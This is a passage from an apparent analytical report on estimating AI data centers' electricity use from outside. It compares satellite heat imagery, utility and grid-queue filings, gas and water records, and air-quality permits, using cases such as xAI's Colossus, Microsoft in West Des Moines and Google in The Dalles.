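In the main analysis *k* is 60, or five years. Marinoni and colleagues lined up the sites by the month in which each began operating. In that month the average temperature rose by 2.07°C, and the rise at individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1°C. Changing the baseline to between one and ten years made almost no difference. They also measured a rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometers away, and some effect up to 10 kilometers.

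The study attributes the rise to the heat of computing, but it has no control group. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, argues that the satellites detected the buildings themselves. A roof or parking lot in the sun can be 20 to 35°C warmer than the grass it replaces. A 500-meter pixel covers 250,000 square meters, so 25,000 square meters of new roof and paving, each 20°C warmer than grass, would raise the pixel's average by 2°C. A 9°C rise would require 112,500 square meters, and many large campuses have that much roof and paving.

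Masley also calculates how much warming the waste heat could cause. If a 100 MW data center somehow delivered all its heat to the ground within 1.6 kilometers, each square meter would receive about 12.5 watts. An outdoor surface loses at least 10 watts per square meter for every degree it warms, so the rise could not exceed 1.25°C. Marinoni and colleagues report about 1.5°C at that distance. Masley's more realistic assumption, that 2–5% of the heat reaches the ground, gives at most 0.05°C. Most sites in the study were also much smaller than 100 MW. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, puts them at around 10 to 20 MW and likewise concludes that roofs and car parks are enough to explain the result. (Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which earns its living from the data center industry.)

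This calculation is most convincing for land at a distance from the data center. In the pixel that contains the data center, 15 MW of heat is 60 watts per square meter, enough to warm the surface by several degrees if it all stayed there. It probably doesn't, because cooling equipment blows the heat upward and the wind carries it away. If 5% reached the surface, the rise would be about 0.3°C.

Neither explanation accounts for the sudden jump. Construction takes many months, so new roofs and paving should warm a site before it opens. Masley first suggested that builders finish the roof and parking lot last, then withdrew the part about roofs after hearing from people who know more about construction, and now calls the jump "a deep mystery". Waste heat doesn't explain it any better, since operators usually fill a data center with servers over months or years. The opening dates in the database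 may also be unreliable. The smallest rise was 0.3°C, which is strange because ordinary weather should have made at least a few sites cooler than their five-year average. That suggests a problem in the data or the processing that has little to do with either explanation.

Comparing data centers with warehouses would do much to show whether waste heat causes the warming. Researchers would pair each data center with a warehouse that opened at about the same time, on similar land in the same climate, with a similar area of roof and paving. If temperatures rose by 2°C at the data centers and 1.9°C at the warehouses, waste heat would explain only about 0.1°C of the rise. Sites like Vineland, where a building stands finished for some time before the power comes on, offer another test. A temperature rise on completion would suggest that the building itself causes warming, and any further rise once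 the power is on would suggest that the computing adds to it.

Until someone does this, the study is poor evidence that satellites can detect a data center's heat with 500-meter pixels. If the objection is right, the rise shows only that someone built something large, which Sentinel-2 images show much more clearly.

### From warm equipment to megawatts

Scott Herman, SatVu's chief technology officer, claims in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) that thermal images confirm what is running, when, "and at what intensity". The release describes a gas-liquefaction plant in Australia as running at 50% of capacity, but doesn't explain how SatVu arrived at the figure or how large the error might be. A simpler and stronger example is HotSat-2's image of a Cuban oil refinery on April 25, 2026, which SatVu says showed activity two days before the government announced the first products.

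Research on power plants offers some evidence that heat can be measured from a distance. In *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies*, the temperature of the plume in infrared images fell visibly as operators shut down one of the reactors at the Georgia plant. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) summarizes other work in which satellite and aerial images showed whether a reactor was on, and its heat could be correlated with its power. Some plants discharge their heat into a lake, where infrared sensors can measure the same water surface from which the heat escapes. In *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery*, Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues report laboratory experiments in which the variation in surface temperature increased in proportion to the heat flowing from the water into the air.

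A data center's load is harder to estimate from thermal images than that of the Vogtle nuclear plant. Vogtle's cooling towers have no fans, so the heat itself drives the flow of air, and less heat means a cooler plume. A data center's control system can adjust its fans to keep the cooling water at a steady temperature, so the load might double with little change in what the sensor measures.

The closest published method for towers with fans comes from US intelligence work on suspected weapons factories. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes software that estimates a tower's heat from thermal images. The software starts with an assumed temperature for the water entering the tower, calculates how warm the tower should look at that temperature, and adjusts the assumption until the result matches the image. It then calculates the heat from the change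 in the water or air as it passes through the tower. The analyst must also supply the weather, the water flow and, if the fans are on, the airflow. Outsiders seldom have these figures, although the permit for Google's Omaha site gives the water flow through its towers.

Aleman and Garrett tested their model against 2004 and 2005 measurements of cooling towers at the Savannah River Site, a US government nuclear complex in South Carolina. The government had paid for the measurements because towers at suspected weapons sites often ran for long periods with warm water circulating and the fans off. An analyst looking for spinning fans could easily mistake such a tower for an idle one. Analysts might make the same mistake at a data center in cold weather.

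Ordinary photographs may work as well as thermal images when a cooling tower has a visible plume. *Assessment of mechanical draft cooling tower thermal emissions from visual images* (Sobecki, 2023) estimated a tower's heat from its plume with an average error of 6–12% relative to observed power output. That is more accurate than most satellite estimates of a data center's capacity, but many data centers have no cooling towers, and a tower's plume often disappears in warm, dry air.

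An analyst could estimate a site's heat output by counting the cooling units that look warm. If 30 of 40 identical 5 MW units are on, the site is rejecting at most about 150 MW. The true figure could be far lower, because operators often save electricity by running many fans slowly instead of a few at full speed. Transformers may be a better gauge, since they shed their heat through surfaces that the sensor can see, but their heat isn't proportional to the load. Part of it is constant whenever the transformer is connected, and the rest rises with the square of the current. A transformer that gives off 100 kW of constant heat and another 400 kW at full load gives off 200 kW at half load, or 40% of the maximum. Wind and the transformer's own cooling fans would make the difference between half and full load harder to detect.

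No one appears to have published a comparison of thermal satellite images of a data center with its metered load. Thermal images are good evidence that large equipment is on, and can sometimes show which parts of a campus are idle, but without such a comparison, any estimate in megawatts is a guess with an unknown error. A bitcoin mine in Texas would be a good place to make the comparison. Miners there often shut down for a few hours when electricity is expensive, so a satellite could photograph the same equipment at very different loads, and the utility's meter would record the actual load each time.

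## Utility filings, grid requests and power contracts

Outsiders rarely see a utility's meter readings, but they can often find records that utilities and regulators create when a large customer asks for power. These records give power in megawatts, so outsiders don't have to estimate it from fans or warm surfaces. However, the amount a developer requests can differ enormously from the amount a meter records.

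### Four megawatt figures

| Quantity | Meaning | Where to find it | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested power | What a developer has asked for | The interconnection queue, a list of pending requests for grid connections | The grid operator, the local utility and the applicant; the public may see only totals |
| Contracted power | The most a supplier has agreed to provide | The service agreement, sometimes filed in a regulator's docket (the official file of a case) | The parties and the regulator; the public may see a redacted copy |
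| Connected power | The most that the lines and substations in service can deliver | The utility's notice that it has energized a substation | The utility and the grid operator, unless the utility makes an announcement |
| Drawn power | What the site is actually using | Meter data | The utility and the customer, and authorities with the legal power to demand it |

Only the power a site actually draws measures its activity. A meter records the energy used over a period, and dividing that by the number of hours gives the average power. A site that uses 72,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month (720 hours) therefore draws 100 MW on average. Readings taken at least hourly can also give clues to the workload.

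Public figures for electricity use tend to cover whole regions or industries. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies Memphis and much of the surrounding region, reported about 1% growth in electricity sales in its results through the second quarter of 2026. According to the American Public Power Association, the growth came mainly from data processing, hosting and related services. This is evidence of more computing in the region, but outsiders can't use it to identify growth at a particular site.

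Governments could get much more information about power use. Koopmanschap and Barten list eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, and five include monitoring power consumption. A government could order its own utilities to hand over meter data, but a foreign government would need a way to check that the data were complete.

### Why requests exceed real demand

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid in most of the state. By mid-2026, it was tracking more than 438 GW of requests from large users, meaning sites with a peak demand above 75 MW (ERCOT, 2026). Nearly 90% of the requests came from data centers. The total is about five times the record demand on the Texas grid, 85.5 GW. Latitude Media put the total at 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025.

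Many of these data centers will never be built. Matthew Boms, who runs a Texas energy trade group, blames speculators who join the grid queue without doing the work to finance and build anything. He says in ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* that companies could join by filling out an information form.

Serious developers inflate the total too. A company that needs one 300 MW site may apply in three places because it doesn't know which utility will offer power first. The queues grow by 900 MW, and the company later abandons two of the requests. If the sites are in different regions, no single grid operator can see the duplication.

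The later stages of the Texas queue are much smaller. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down the 445.8 GW that applicants had requested as of April 2026. About 321 GW (72%) had no studies, and only 5.9 GW was "observed energized". lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an anonymous compilation of ERCOT's slides, gives 3.9 GW for March. By either figure, only about 1% of the requested power was in use.

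Even the "observed energized" figure can overstate the power that these sites draw at any one time, because ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) defines it by the highest consumption that each project has ever reached. If one site peaked at 200 MW in January and another at 300 MW in August, they count as 500 MW even if they have never drawn that much together.

The other 99% of requests are not necessarily all speculative, because most are less than two years old and the Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from concept to operation at 18 to 30 months. Developers could eventually build several times that 1% and still leave most of the queue unbuilt.

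### Rules to filter the Texas queue

Texas legislators addressed duplicate requests in Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025. The law requires a large customer to disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead it to change or withdraw the one it is filing. This requirement doesn't cover requests in other states. The law also sets a fee of at least $100,000 for the first study, which is small for a company planning a billion-dollar data center but makes filing dozens of speculative applications more expensive.

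ERCOT then replaced its one-at-a-time studies with a batch process, which the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved on June 18, 2026. In the first batch, called Batch Zero, projects that have already completed certain studies can keep the capacity they received in those studies ("base load"). Less advanced projects compete for what the grid can support ("studied load") and may get all, some or none of what they asked for. All other projects must wait for a later batch.

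The strictest requirements come after the studies, when developers must post financial security and prove that they control enough land to build. ERCOT currently plans a June 2027 deadline for this. Until then, a project's place in Batch Zero shows that its developer has filed paperwork, but not that anyone has committed the money to build it.

In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the state's interconnection queue. Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, reports that a project could lose access to the grid if it fails to disclose its ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. The audit covers about 250 to 300 projects, with 200 GW of future demand, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026).

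In ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), staff recommended postponing the long-term load forecast until the audit established which projects were base load, because verified projects would make the forecast more accurate. The forecast depends partly on the same grid requests the audit is checking, so it is not fully independent evidence of construction.

Little of this gives the public a list of sites. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) reports that ERCOT sent its provisional classifications to utilities on September 3 and gave projects three business days to dispute a reclassification. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) describes plans to send transmission companies regular reports on projects in their areas and to let customers look up their own projects online. Outsiders have neither kind of access. Proposed power plants are easier to follow because ERCOT regularly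 publishes a list of them by name.

Other regions are changing their procedures, though not always to remove speculators. Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* reports that in July 2026 MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, announced a separate, faster study process for large loads. The announcement was one of the first responses to orders that federal regulators sent to six grid operators.

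### Colossus in the utility's figures

Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, has published unusually detailed figures for Colossus 1. MLGW buys its electricity from TVA and holds the power contract with xAI (LPM, 2024). Its statements therefore cover the request, the approval and the connection, but not the power the site draws.

In May 2025, MLGW (2025) reported that xAI had requested 300 MW for the site in two stages of 150 MW each. TVA's board had approved the first stage but not the second. So far 150 MW had been connected, 8 MW from an existing substation next door and 142 MW from a new one. MLGW wrote that the facility was "receiving" 150 MW, but used the more careful phrase "energized to receive" in its summary. The site could have been drawing much less, and xAI had agreed to cut its use when demand on the grid was high.

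Earlier documents divide the same 150 MW differently. According to MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*, the utility planned to upgrade the existing substation to 50 MW and supply another 100 MW through a new one. Local Memphis reported that xAI would use 8 MW from the existing supply and pay for a 150 MW substation. An analyst who added the 50 MW from the first plan to the 150 MW from the second would get 200 MW, a third more than the utility said it was supplying at that stage.

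The utility also helped outsiders interpret satellite images. In July 2024 it labeled an image of the site, marking the 8 MW substation to the northeast and the future location of a 150 MW one to the northwest. In her study for the Federation of American Scientists, Krawec found a third substation to the southeast in an image from October 2025. It covered roughly the same area as the 150 MW one, so she inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

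The inference agrees with xAI's second request, but this is a weak test because MLGW had announced the second substation and its size five months before the image. Ground area is also a rough measure of a substation's power, because two substations of the same area can hold different transformers, and an owner may leave space for more. Krawec acknowledges that exact estimates from images may not be feasible. The comparison was reasonable here because both substations served the same customer and were built within about a year of each other.

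A finished substation doesn't prove that the customer has a contract to use it. WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants* reports that TVA's board authorized up to 150 MW of additional firm power for xAI through MLGW in early 2026, but it doesn't name the site. If the vote concerned the second request for Colossus 1, the third substation was visible from space months before xAI had permission to draw firm power through it.

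The records for Colossus 2 are much less certain. MLGW received an initial request for 260 MW at the site but never studied it, and later discussed options between 260 MW and 1.1 GW. As of May 2025, it was still waiting for a final request, and the site was using little electricity. On November 29, 2026, Musk posted that a new 500-kilovolt connection to TVA would add almost 1 GW. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) found no TVA statement specifying the capacity, date or line. Musk may well be right, but an analyst should record the added capacity as a company announcement until there is confirmation from TVA or evidence of a substation.

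Reporters can request records from Memphis's utility, MLGW, because the city owns it. The Daily Memphian's *Where will xAI rank among Memphis water users?* (June 2024) reported, based on a public-records request, that xAI could become one of MLGW's five largest customers. Private utilities usually don't have to answer such requests, so outsiders rely more on the cases those utilities bring before regulators.

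### What a regulator's docket reveals

In October 2024, Entergy Louisiana, a private utility, asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve three gas-fired power plants, mainly because of a data center that Meta was planning in Richland Parish. The plants would have a combined capacity of 2,262 MW and cost about $3.2 billion. The commission approved them in August 2025.

Anyone could read the application and much of the testimony in docket U-37425. The public version gave the size and cost of the plants and described the transmission work. It left out the terms of the electric service agreement with Meta's subsidiary, which only the commission and parties that had accepted confidentiality rules could see.

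The plants' capacity is only a rough guide to the data center's future load, because utilities need spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance and can also serve a customer from existing plants. A utility that builds 2,262 MW for a new customer could be planning for a load some way below or above that figure. The plants' capacity is still much stronger evidence than an entry in a queue, because the utility had to justify billions of dollars of spending to a regulator, with opponents questioning its witnesses.

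A docket can also give early warning. Gas plants take years to build, so the utility has to apply long before the data center reaches full power. Satellite images of the site at that stage might show only bare ground.

### When a site makes its own power

Behind-the-meter power is electricity that a site generates and uses without passing it through the utility's meter. MLGW has no authority over xAI's gas turbines, and its records don't include their output. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes dozens of temporary turbines powering the expansion in the Memphis area.

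Grid records can omit much of a site's power. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has 340 MW of IT power, which implies 476 MW of facility power, assuming a peak PUE of 1.4. The two requests to MLGW total only 300 MW. If the assumption is right, the site would need at least 176 MW from other sources to run at full capacity, and someone who looked only at grid records would miss more than a third of its power.

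In Texas, ERCOT now formally allows customers with their own generators to connect under a limit on how much they take from the grid, which reduces the transmission capacity they need. The developer of a 500 MW data center with 300 MW of generation might request only 200 MW of grid power. That request would understate the site's load, whereas the more common problem is requests that overstate it.

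Epoch AI finds that data centers that start with their own power almost always connect to the grid eventually, so they still need a substation. Those that burn gas also leave records with the companies that deliver the gas and the agencies that regulate emissions, including permits for the turbines.

**Gas deliveries.** US interstate pipelines must post how much gas they have scheduled for delivery at each point on their systems, usually by day. An analyst can convert the gas into electricity:

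Average power in MW = gas per day in MMBtu ÷ 24 ÷ heat rate

An MMBtu is a million British thermal units, the unit in which pipelines sell gas. A generator's heat rate is the number of MMBtu it needs to produce one megawatt-hour. A simple gas turbine needs about 10, so a delivery of 24,000 MMBtu a day would support about 100 MW. An efficient plant that also uses the turbine's exhaust heat might need 6.5 and get about 154 MW from the same gas. The analyst has to know the type of generator to tell which figure applies.

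The method works best when one delivery point serves one site. Colossus 1 gets its gas from a 16-inch city main that also serves other customers, so the pipeline company's posting for Memphis would combine xAI's gas with theirs. Pipelines that operate within a single state generally don't have to post at all. Federal regulators tried to extend the rule to large ones in 2008, but an appeals court struck down the extension in 2011. This leaves a serious gap in Texas, which has a very large network of these pipelines.

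The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes hourly emissions, fuel use and electrical output for many fossil-fuel power plants. If a plant supplies only one data center, its output approximates the data center's hourly electricity use, and so its activity, for which outsiders usually have no meter readings. Operators report after the end of each quarter, so the data can be several months old.

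The main federal programs that require these reports generally cover units whose generator is larger than 25 MW and produces electricity for sale. Twenty 16 MW turbines could supply 320 MW while each stays below the size threshold. A company that owns its turbines and uses all the electricity itself may also fall outside the rules. The three Entergy plants in Louisiana are large and sell power to the public, so they will have to report, but their output will serve the whole grid, so outsiders won't be able to tell from it how much goes to Meta.

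Smaller plants may appear in the records of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects data on fuel use and generation from grid-connected plants of 1 MW or more. The figures are monthly or annual, which is enough to estimate average power but not to see when a training run started. Plants with no grid connection don't have to file.

### Official surveys of data centers

The United States has no complete public register of how much electricity each data center uses. The EIA announced pilot surveys of data centers in 2026, covering Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia. Its statistics for commercial buildings normally describe groups of buildings, not individual ones.

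Texas has gone further as part of the governor's audit, with a survey much broader than the list of projects in Batch Zero (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). ERCOT published the questions on September 18 while it continued to check whether projects waiting for a connection were ready to build (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). The governor's order covers expected power and water needs, plans for on-site generation and cooling technology. The answers could reveal behind-the-meter power that the grid queue misses, but the figures for expected power are plans that operators report themselves.

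ERCOT aimed to finish the audit in December 2026 (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). A table of individual sites would let analysts compare each operator's answers with satellite images and permits. Statewide totals would mainly help ERCOT's planners, since a 200 MW overstatement at one site would be too small to notice in a total of hundreds of gigawatts.

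The European Union already requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report their total energy consumption, among other measures, every year. This makes the underlying database far more useful than a list of connection requests, but the European Commission publishes only national and EU totals and keeps the reports on individual sites confidential. A yearly total would also not reveal a training run of a few months at a site that was otherwise little used. Data centers used exclusively for defense or civil protection don't have to report.

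## Water records

In many American cities, a private company supplies electricity but a public body supplies water, so reporters can sometimes obtain a data center's water records when they can't get its power records. Evaporation removes a known amount of heat per liter, so an analyst can roughly estimate a data center's power use from its water bill. This method depends on the cooling system, however, and many new AI data centers evaporate almost no water.

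### Withdrawal, consumption and discharge

In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish three quantities that news reports often confuse. Withdrawal is the water a site takes in. Consumption is the part that doesn't come back, mostly because it evaporates. Discharge is the rest, which usually goes down the sewer. They estimate that US data centers consume about 75% of what they withdraw, compared with about 12% for other users of public water.

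A utility bill shows withdrawal, because the meter is on the incoming pipe. State withdrawal reports cover whoever takes water from a river or the ground. In Iowa, anyone who uses more than 25,000 gallons a day needs a state permit, according to Business Record's *Energy, water use under close watch as data centers expand in Iowa*. But nearly all large US data centers buy from a local water system, so state records will usually list the utility, not the data center.

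Discharge is harder to trace. A site that releases water into a river needs a permit under the federal Clean Water Act and must report what it releases, but most data centers send their wastewater to the local treatment plant. Microsoft (2026) reports that most of its sites have no discharge meters. For those sites, it estimates consumption and subtracts that from withdrawal to get discharge. Even the operator, then, often has only an estimate of consumption, the quantity most closely tied to heat.

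### From water to heat

Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules (MJ) of heat. A megawatt-hour is 3,600 MJ, so removing that much heat by evaporation alone takes about 1,500 kilograms of water, or 1.5 cubic meters. A site that removes 100 MW of heat this way for 30 days removes 72,000 megawatt-hours in total and evaporates about 108,000 cubic meters of water, or 28.5 million gallons. That is nearly a million gallons a day.

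The site has to buy more water than it evaporates. Evaporation leaves dissolved salts behind, and operators flush out some of the water before the salts damage the equipment. If they let the salts reach *C* times their concentration in the incoming water, then:

Withdrawal = evaporation × *C* ÷ (*C* − 1)

At *C* = 4, the site withdraws 144,000 cubic meters of water and evaporates 108,000, or 75%, which matches the average that Han and colleagues report. The withdrawal comes to about 1.3 million gallons a day. Han and colleagues calculate that 100 MW of IT power with evaporative cooling generally needs a peak allocation of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day, so this simple estimate is realistic.

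An analyst with a water bill can run the sum backward:

Heat removed by evaporation, in MW = cubic meters evaporated ÷ 1.5 ÷ hours

Suppose a site's water bill shows 144,000 cubic meters over 30 days, and the analyst knows only that between 50% and 90% of it evaporated. Evaporation then removed an average of 67 to 120 MW of heat. If all the water went to cooling towers, the site drew at least about 67 MW on average. The bill alone can't establish an upper limit, because the site may have removed additional heat with air alone. If the analyst establishes that the site had no other cooling, 120 MW can serve as a rough ceiling. The actual figure could be higher because cooling towers also remove some heat by warming the air, especially in cold weather.

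### A test with Microsoft's own figures

Microsoft's 2026 data sheet gives both electricity and water use for 29 locations in the year to June 2025, so it can be used to check how well water use predicts electricity use. The table gives the most heat the water could have removed, calculated as if every liter evaporated.

| Location | Average power, from electricity use | Most heat the water could have removed | Heat as a share of power |
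|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 39 MW | 32 MW | 83% |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 109 MW | 75 MW | 69% |
| Quincy, Washington | 158 MW | 98 MW | 62% |
| Des Moines, Iowa | 246 MW | 20 MW | 8% |
| Dublin, Ireland | 149 MW | 1.4 MW | 1% |
| Jakarta, Indonesia | 2.5 MW | 6.4 MW | 253% |

Water use gives a fair estimate of power use in Singapore, but in Dublin the estimate is too low by a factor of about 100. The main reason is that Microsoft cools many of its data centers with outside air and adds water only on hot days. *Inside Microsoft's two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* (Priest and Solomon, 2026) reports that cooling needs water for less than 5% of the year in Dublin, about 10% in Virginia and up to 40% in Phoenix.

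An analyst who used water withdrawals to calculate a minimum for power use in Jakarta would instead have gotten a figure that was too high. Microsoft's data centers there withdrew more water than the heat from their electricity could have evaporated, even if half the water went down the drain. Microsoft doesn't explain the excess. Some of it may have gone to offices and landscaping, which account for a larger share of water use at a small site. The figure may also be inaccurate, because Microsoft estimates withdrawals where it has no bills.

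### West Des Moines in July 2022

The best-known water figure for a training run comes from an Associated Press report, O'Brien and Fingerhut (2023), in *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft’s water consumption*. Microsoft pumped about 11.5 million gallons into its cluster of data centers in West Des Moines, Iowa, in July 2022, the month before OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4. The local water utility supplied the figure, which was about 6% of all the water used in its district. (Techstrong IT later gave the same number for the summer of 2023, a year after the training had ended.)

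If all 11.5 million gallons (about 43,500 cubic meters) evaporated, the water removed 29,000 megawatt-hours of heat, or an average of 39 MW over the month. Microsoft (2025) says the water cycles through the system two to five times before the remainder goes to the treatment plant. If that means the salts become two to five times as concentrated, 50–80% of the water evaporates, and the average falls to 20–31 MW.

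The Iowa data centers used water only in the hottest hours and cooled with outside air alone below 29.4°C (85°F), so this figure does not show the power of the supercomputer that trained GPT-4. Microsoft's *Iowa, USA* (2023) reports that they used 0.19 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of IT energy in 2022, enough to remove at most about 11% of the year's heat. The estimate based on this ratio is quite different. Average IT power was about 26 MW if Microsoft used all of the year's water in July, or about 78 MW if it used a third of it that month.

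The weather also makes it hard to compare one month with another. If one July has 100 hours above 29.4°C and the next has 200, the water bill could double with no change in the computing. The temperature and humidity in those hours matter too, because this type of cooling chills the incoming air by evaporating water. A training run entirely in winter might add almost nothing to the bill.

Even a perfect estimate of the heat would not have isolated GPT-4, because the July 2022 figure combines OpenAI's supercomputer with everything else in Microsoft's data centers in the city. The figure presumably covers three data centers, since the Associated Press reported that the fourth and fifth would open in 2023. Microsoft had been building there for its cloud business for a decade.

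Later records suggest that 6% was not unusual. In 2025, when Microsoft had five sites in the city, its share of the water pumped each month was 2–7%, according to Business Record. The share also depends on how much water everyone else uses. Lawn watering and irrigation can take about 40% of the water at peak times, and the utility told Axios (*The three largest water users in West Des Moines*, 2026) that a lawn-watering ban had skewed the 2025 figures. A ban would raise Microsoft's percentage even if the company used no more water.

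The reporters knew where to look because Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had said in May 2023 that the supercomputer was in Iowa. The water figure is consistent with his account, but nobody could have discovered the training run from that figure.

The utility's contract with Microsoft is a better guide to the site's size than the water bills. Wisconsin Public Radio's *An Iowa City With Five Microsoft Data Center Complexes* (2025) reports that the contract allows Microsoft to use up to 5 million gallons a day. Microsoft used 68.5 million gallons in 2024, an average of about 187,000 a day. By Han and colleagues' rule of thumb, 5 million gallons a day would support between 200 MW and 1 GW of IT power, while the water Microsoft actually used would suggest about 20 MW. The estimate from the contract spans a very wide range, and the contract leaves room for growth, but the estimate has the right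 order of magnitude.

### The Dalles

In September 2021 Mike Rogoway, a reporter at The Oregonian, asked the city of The Dalles, Oregon, how much water it had supplied to Google's data centers the year before. The city refused, saying the figure was a trade secret. The county's district attorney ordered it to release the records, and the city responded by suing the newspaper (OPB, 2021).

Google agreed to pay the city's legal bills. The mayor explained that the company "was concerned about competitors knowing how they cool their servers," according to RCFP's *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon’s city of The Dalles*. RCFP, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, represented the newspaper. Google later changed its mind, and the city settled in December 2022 after 13 months.

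*We Now Know How Much Water Google's Oregon Data Centers Use* (Moss, 2022) lists 233.3 million gallons for 2019, 279.8 million for 2020 and 355.1 million for 2021. *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show* (Rogoway, 2022) reports that Google's use had nearly tripled in five years and exceeded a quarter of the city's total. Weather alone is unlikely to explain the 52% rise from 2019 to 2021, so the records are good evidence that the site was growing.

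TechRadar's *Google's data center water usage is revealed* gives a lower figure for 2021, 274.5 million gallons. That is 77% of the larger figure, close to the usual ratio of consumption to withdrawal, so TechRadar is probably reporting consumption and the other article withdrawal. If all 274.5 million gallons evaporated, the water removed an average of 79 MW of heat. An analyst who mistook the withdrawal figure for consumption would get 102 MW.

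Under the settlement in Wasco County Circuit Court's *Stipulated General Judgment of Dismissal* (2022), the city releases one total for water use each calendar year. The newspaper can still ask for individual meter readings, but the city can again claim that they are trade secrets. A yearly total can show that a site is expanding, but not what happened there in any one month.

As a result of the case, Google told the Associated Press that it would no longer treat water figures for any of its US data centers as a trade secret, according to KNKX (2022). But researchers writing for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, found that technology companies don't always reveal how much water their data centers use.

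### Closed loops and dry cooling

Many recent AI data centers use closed-loop cooling, in which the same liquid keeps circulating past the chips. The loop itself evaporates no water, but equipment outside still has to pass the heat to the air, and that equipment may evaporate water routinely, only on hot days, or not at all. An analyst therefore can't tell from the term "closed-loop" in a press release whether a site will leave a trace in water records. Han and colleagues describe a campus under construction with a system that "recirculates the same water" but an allocation of 8 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Meta campus in Lebanon, Indiana, that matches these details.

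Microsoft's newer design, introduced in 2024, uses closed loops with dry equipment outside. The company now describes closed-loop cooling at the chip as its standard for 2026 and beyond. Its AI campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, uses this design. This is the Fairwater site whose air-cooled units Epoch AI first mistook for evaporative towers. The city of Racine, which supplies the water, released water-use projections for the campus in September 2025, after an environmental group sued for them (Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Data Centers Could Use 8.4 Million Gallons of Water Per Year* (2025)).

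The site's first phase would use 2.8 million gallons of water a year, according to Vernon Reporter, and later phases would bring the total to 8.4 million. A site that removed 100 MW of heat by evaporation would use 2.8 million gallons in three days. Spread over a year, that amount would remove an average of only 0.8 MW, which is far too low for a large AI campus. The projected peak of 234,000 gallons a day is more informative because it corresponds to about 25 MW of heat. At that rate the site would use the first phase's annual total in 12 days, so an inspector would need daily readings to notice the peak.

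Dry cooling saves water but uses more electricity. Han and colleagues cite companies' statements that water-cooled data centers use 25–35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. The difference over a whole year may be smaller. Of two Nevada data centers with the same owner, the one that relied mainly on dry cooling had a PUE only 6–10% higher. Dry cooling also needs more fans to remove the same heat, which makes the site easier to spot in satellite images.

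Water records are still useful where operators rely on evaporation. According to GIJN, one data center in Iowa consumed a billion gallons in 2024, enough to remove an average of about 290 MW of heat. But Techstrong IT reports that Microsoft's next two buildings in West Des Moines will use what the company calls zero-water cooling. Microsoft's computing there could grow substantially without increasing its water bill.

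## Air-quality, zoning and building permits

A data center needs permission to build, and in the United States it normally also needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute the air when they run. Developers have to describe the site in some detail to get these permits, and many local governments post the documents online. An outsider can therefore sometimes read a list of a site's generators before construction is visible.

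### What each permit discloses

| Permit | When the developer usually applies | What the documents typically contain |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning or site-plan approval | Before construction, often before buying the land | Address, applicant, number and size of buildings |
| Air-quality permit | Before building the equipment that will pollute | Number, model and rating of generators or turbines, and their expected emissions |
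| Building permit | Shortly before work starts on each building | Floor plans, floor area, contractor |

The details in permits vary by place, and a city may withhold floor plans for security reasons. The types of permit also overlap in what they disclose. Epoch AI finds that air permit applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI over gas turbines in Mississippi sets out the rules for air permits. Under federal law, nobody may start building a "major" source of pollution without a permit. In areas with acceptable air, a source generally counts as major if it could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. Mississippi also requires permits for smaller new sources unless one of 15 exemptions applies. Applicants must state the emissions they expect, and the public can comment on applications for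 major sources.

These figures describe what the equipment could emit, so they are evidence of a site's capacity, not its activity. Permit records can also show who is behind a site. A subsidiary called MZX Tech owns the Mississippi plant, but it authorized xAI's vice president of operations to sign its air-quality documents.

### From generators to megawatts

Because a data center's backup generators can often carry its whole load, an analyst with the permit can estimate the site's peak power:

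Peak facility power = (number of generators − spares) × rating of each

Suppose a permit lists 44 generators of 3 MW each, four of them spares. The site's peak facility power is about 120 MW, and its IT power is about 100 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2 or 86 MW at 1.4. If the permit doesn't mention the spares, the analyst will get 132 MW of facility power, which is 10% too high. Air permits may also list the engine's power in horsepower instead of the generator's electrical output. A 4,000-horsepower engine produces about 3 MW of mechanical power, and the generator loses a few percent of that when converting it to electricity.

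The same sum works for turbines that supply a site's main power. The NAACP's complaint lists 27 of them at xAI's Mississippi plant:

| Turbines | Rating of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
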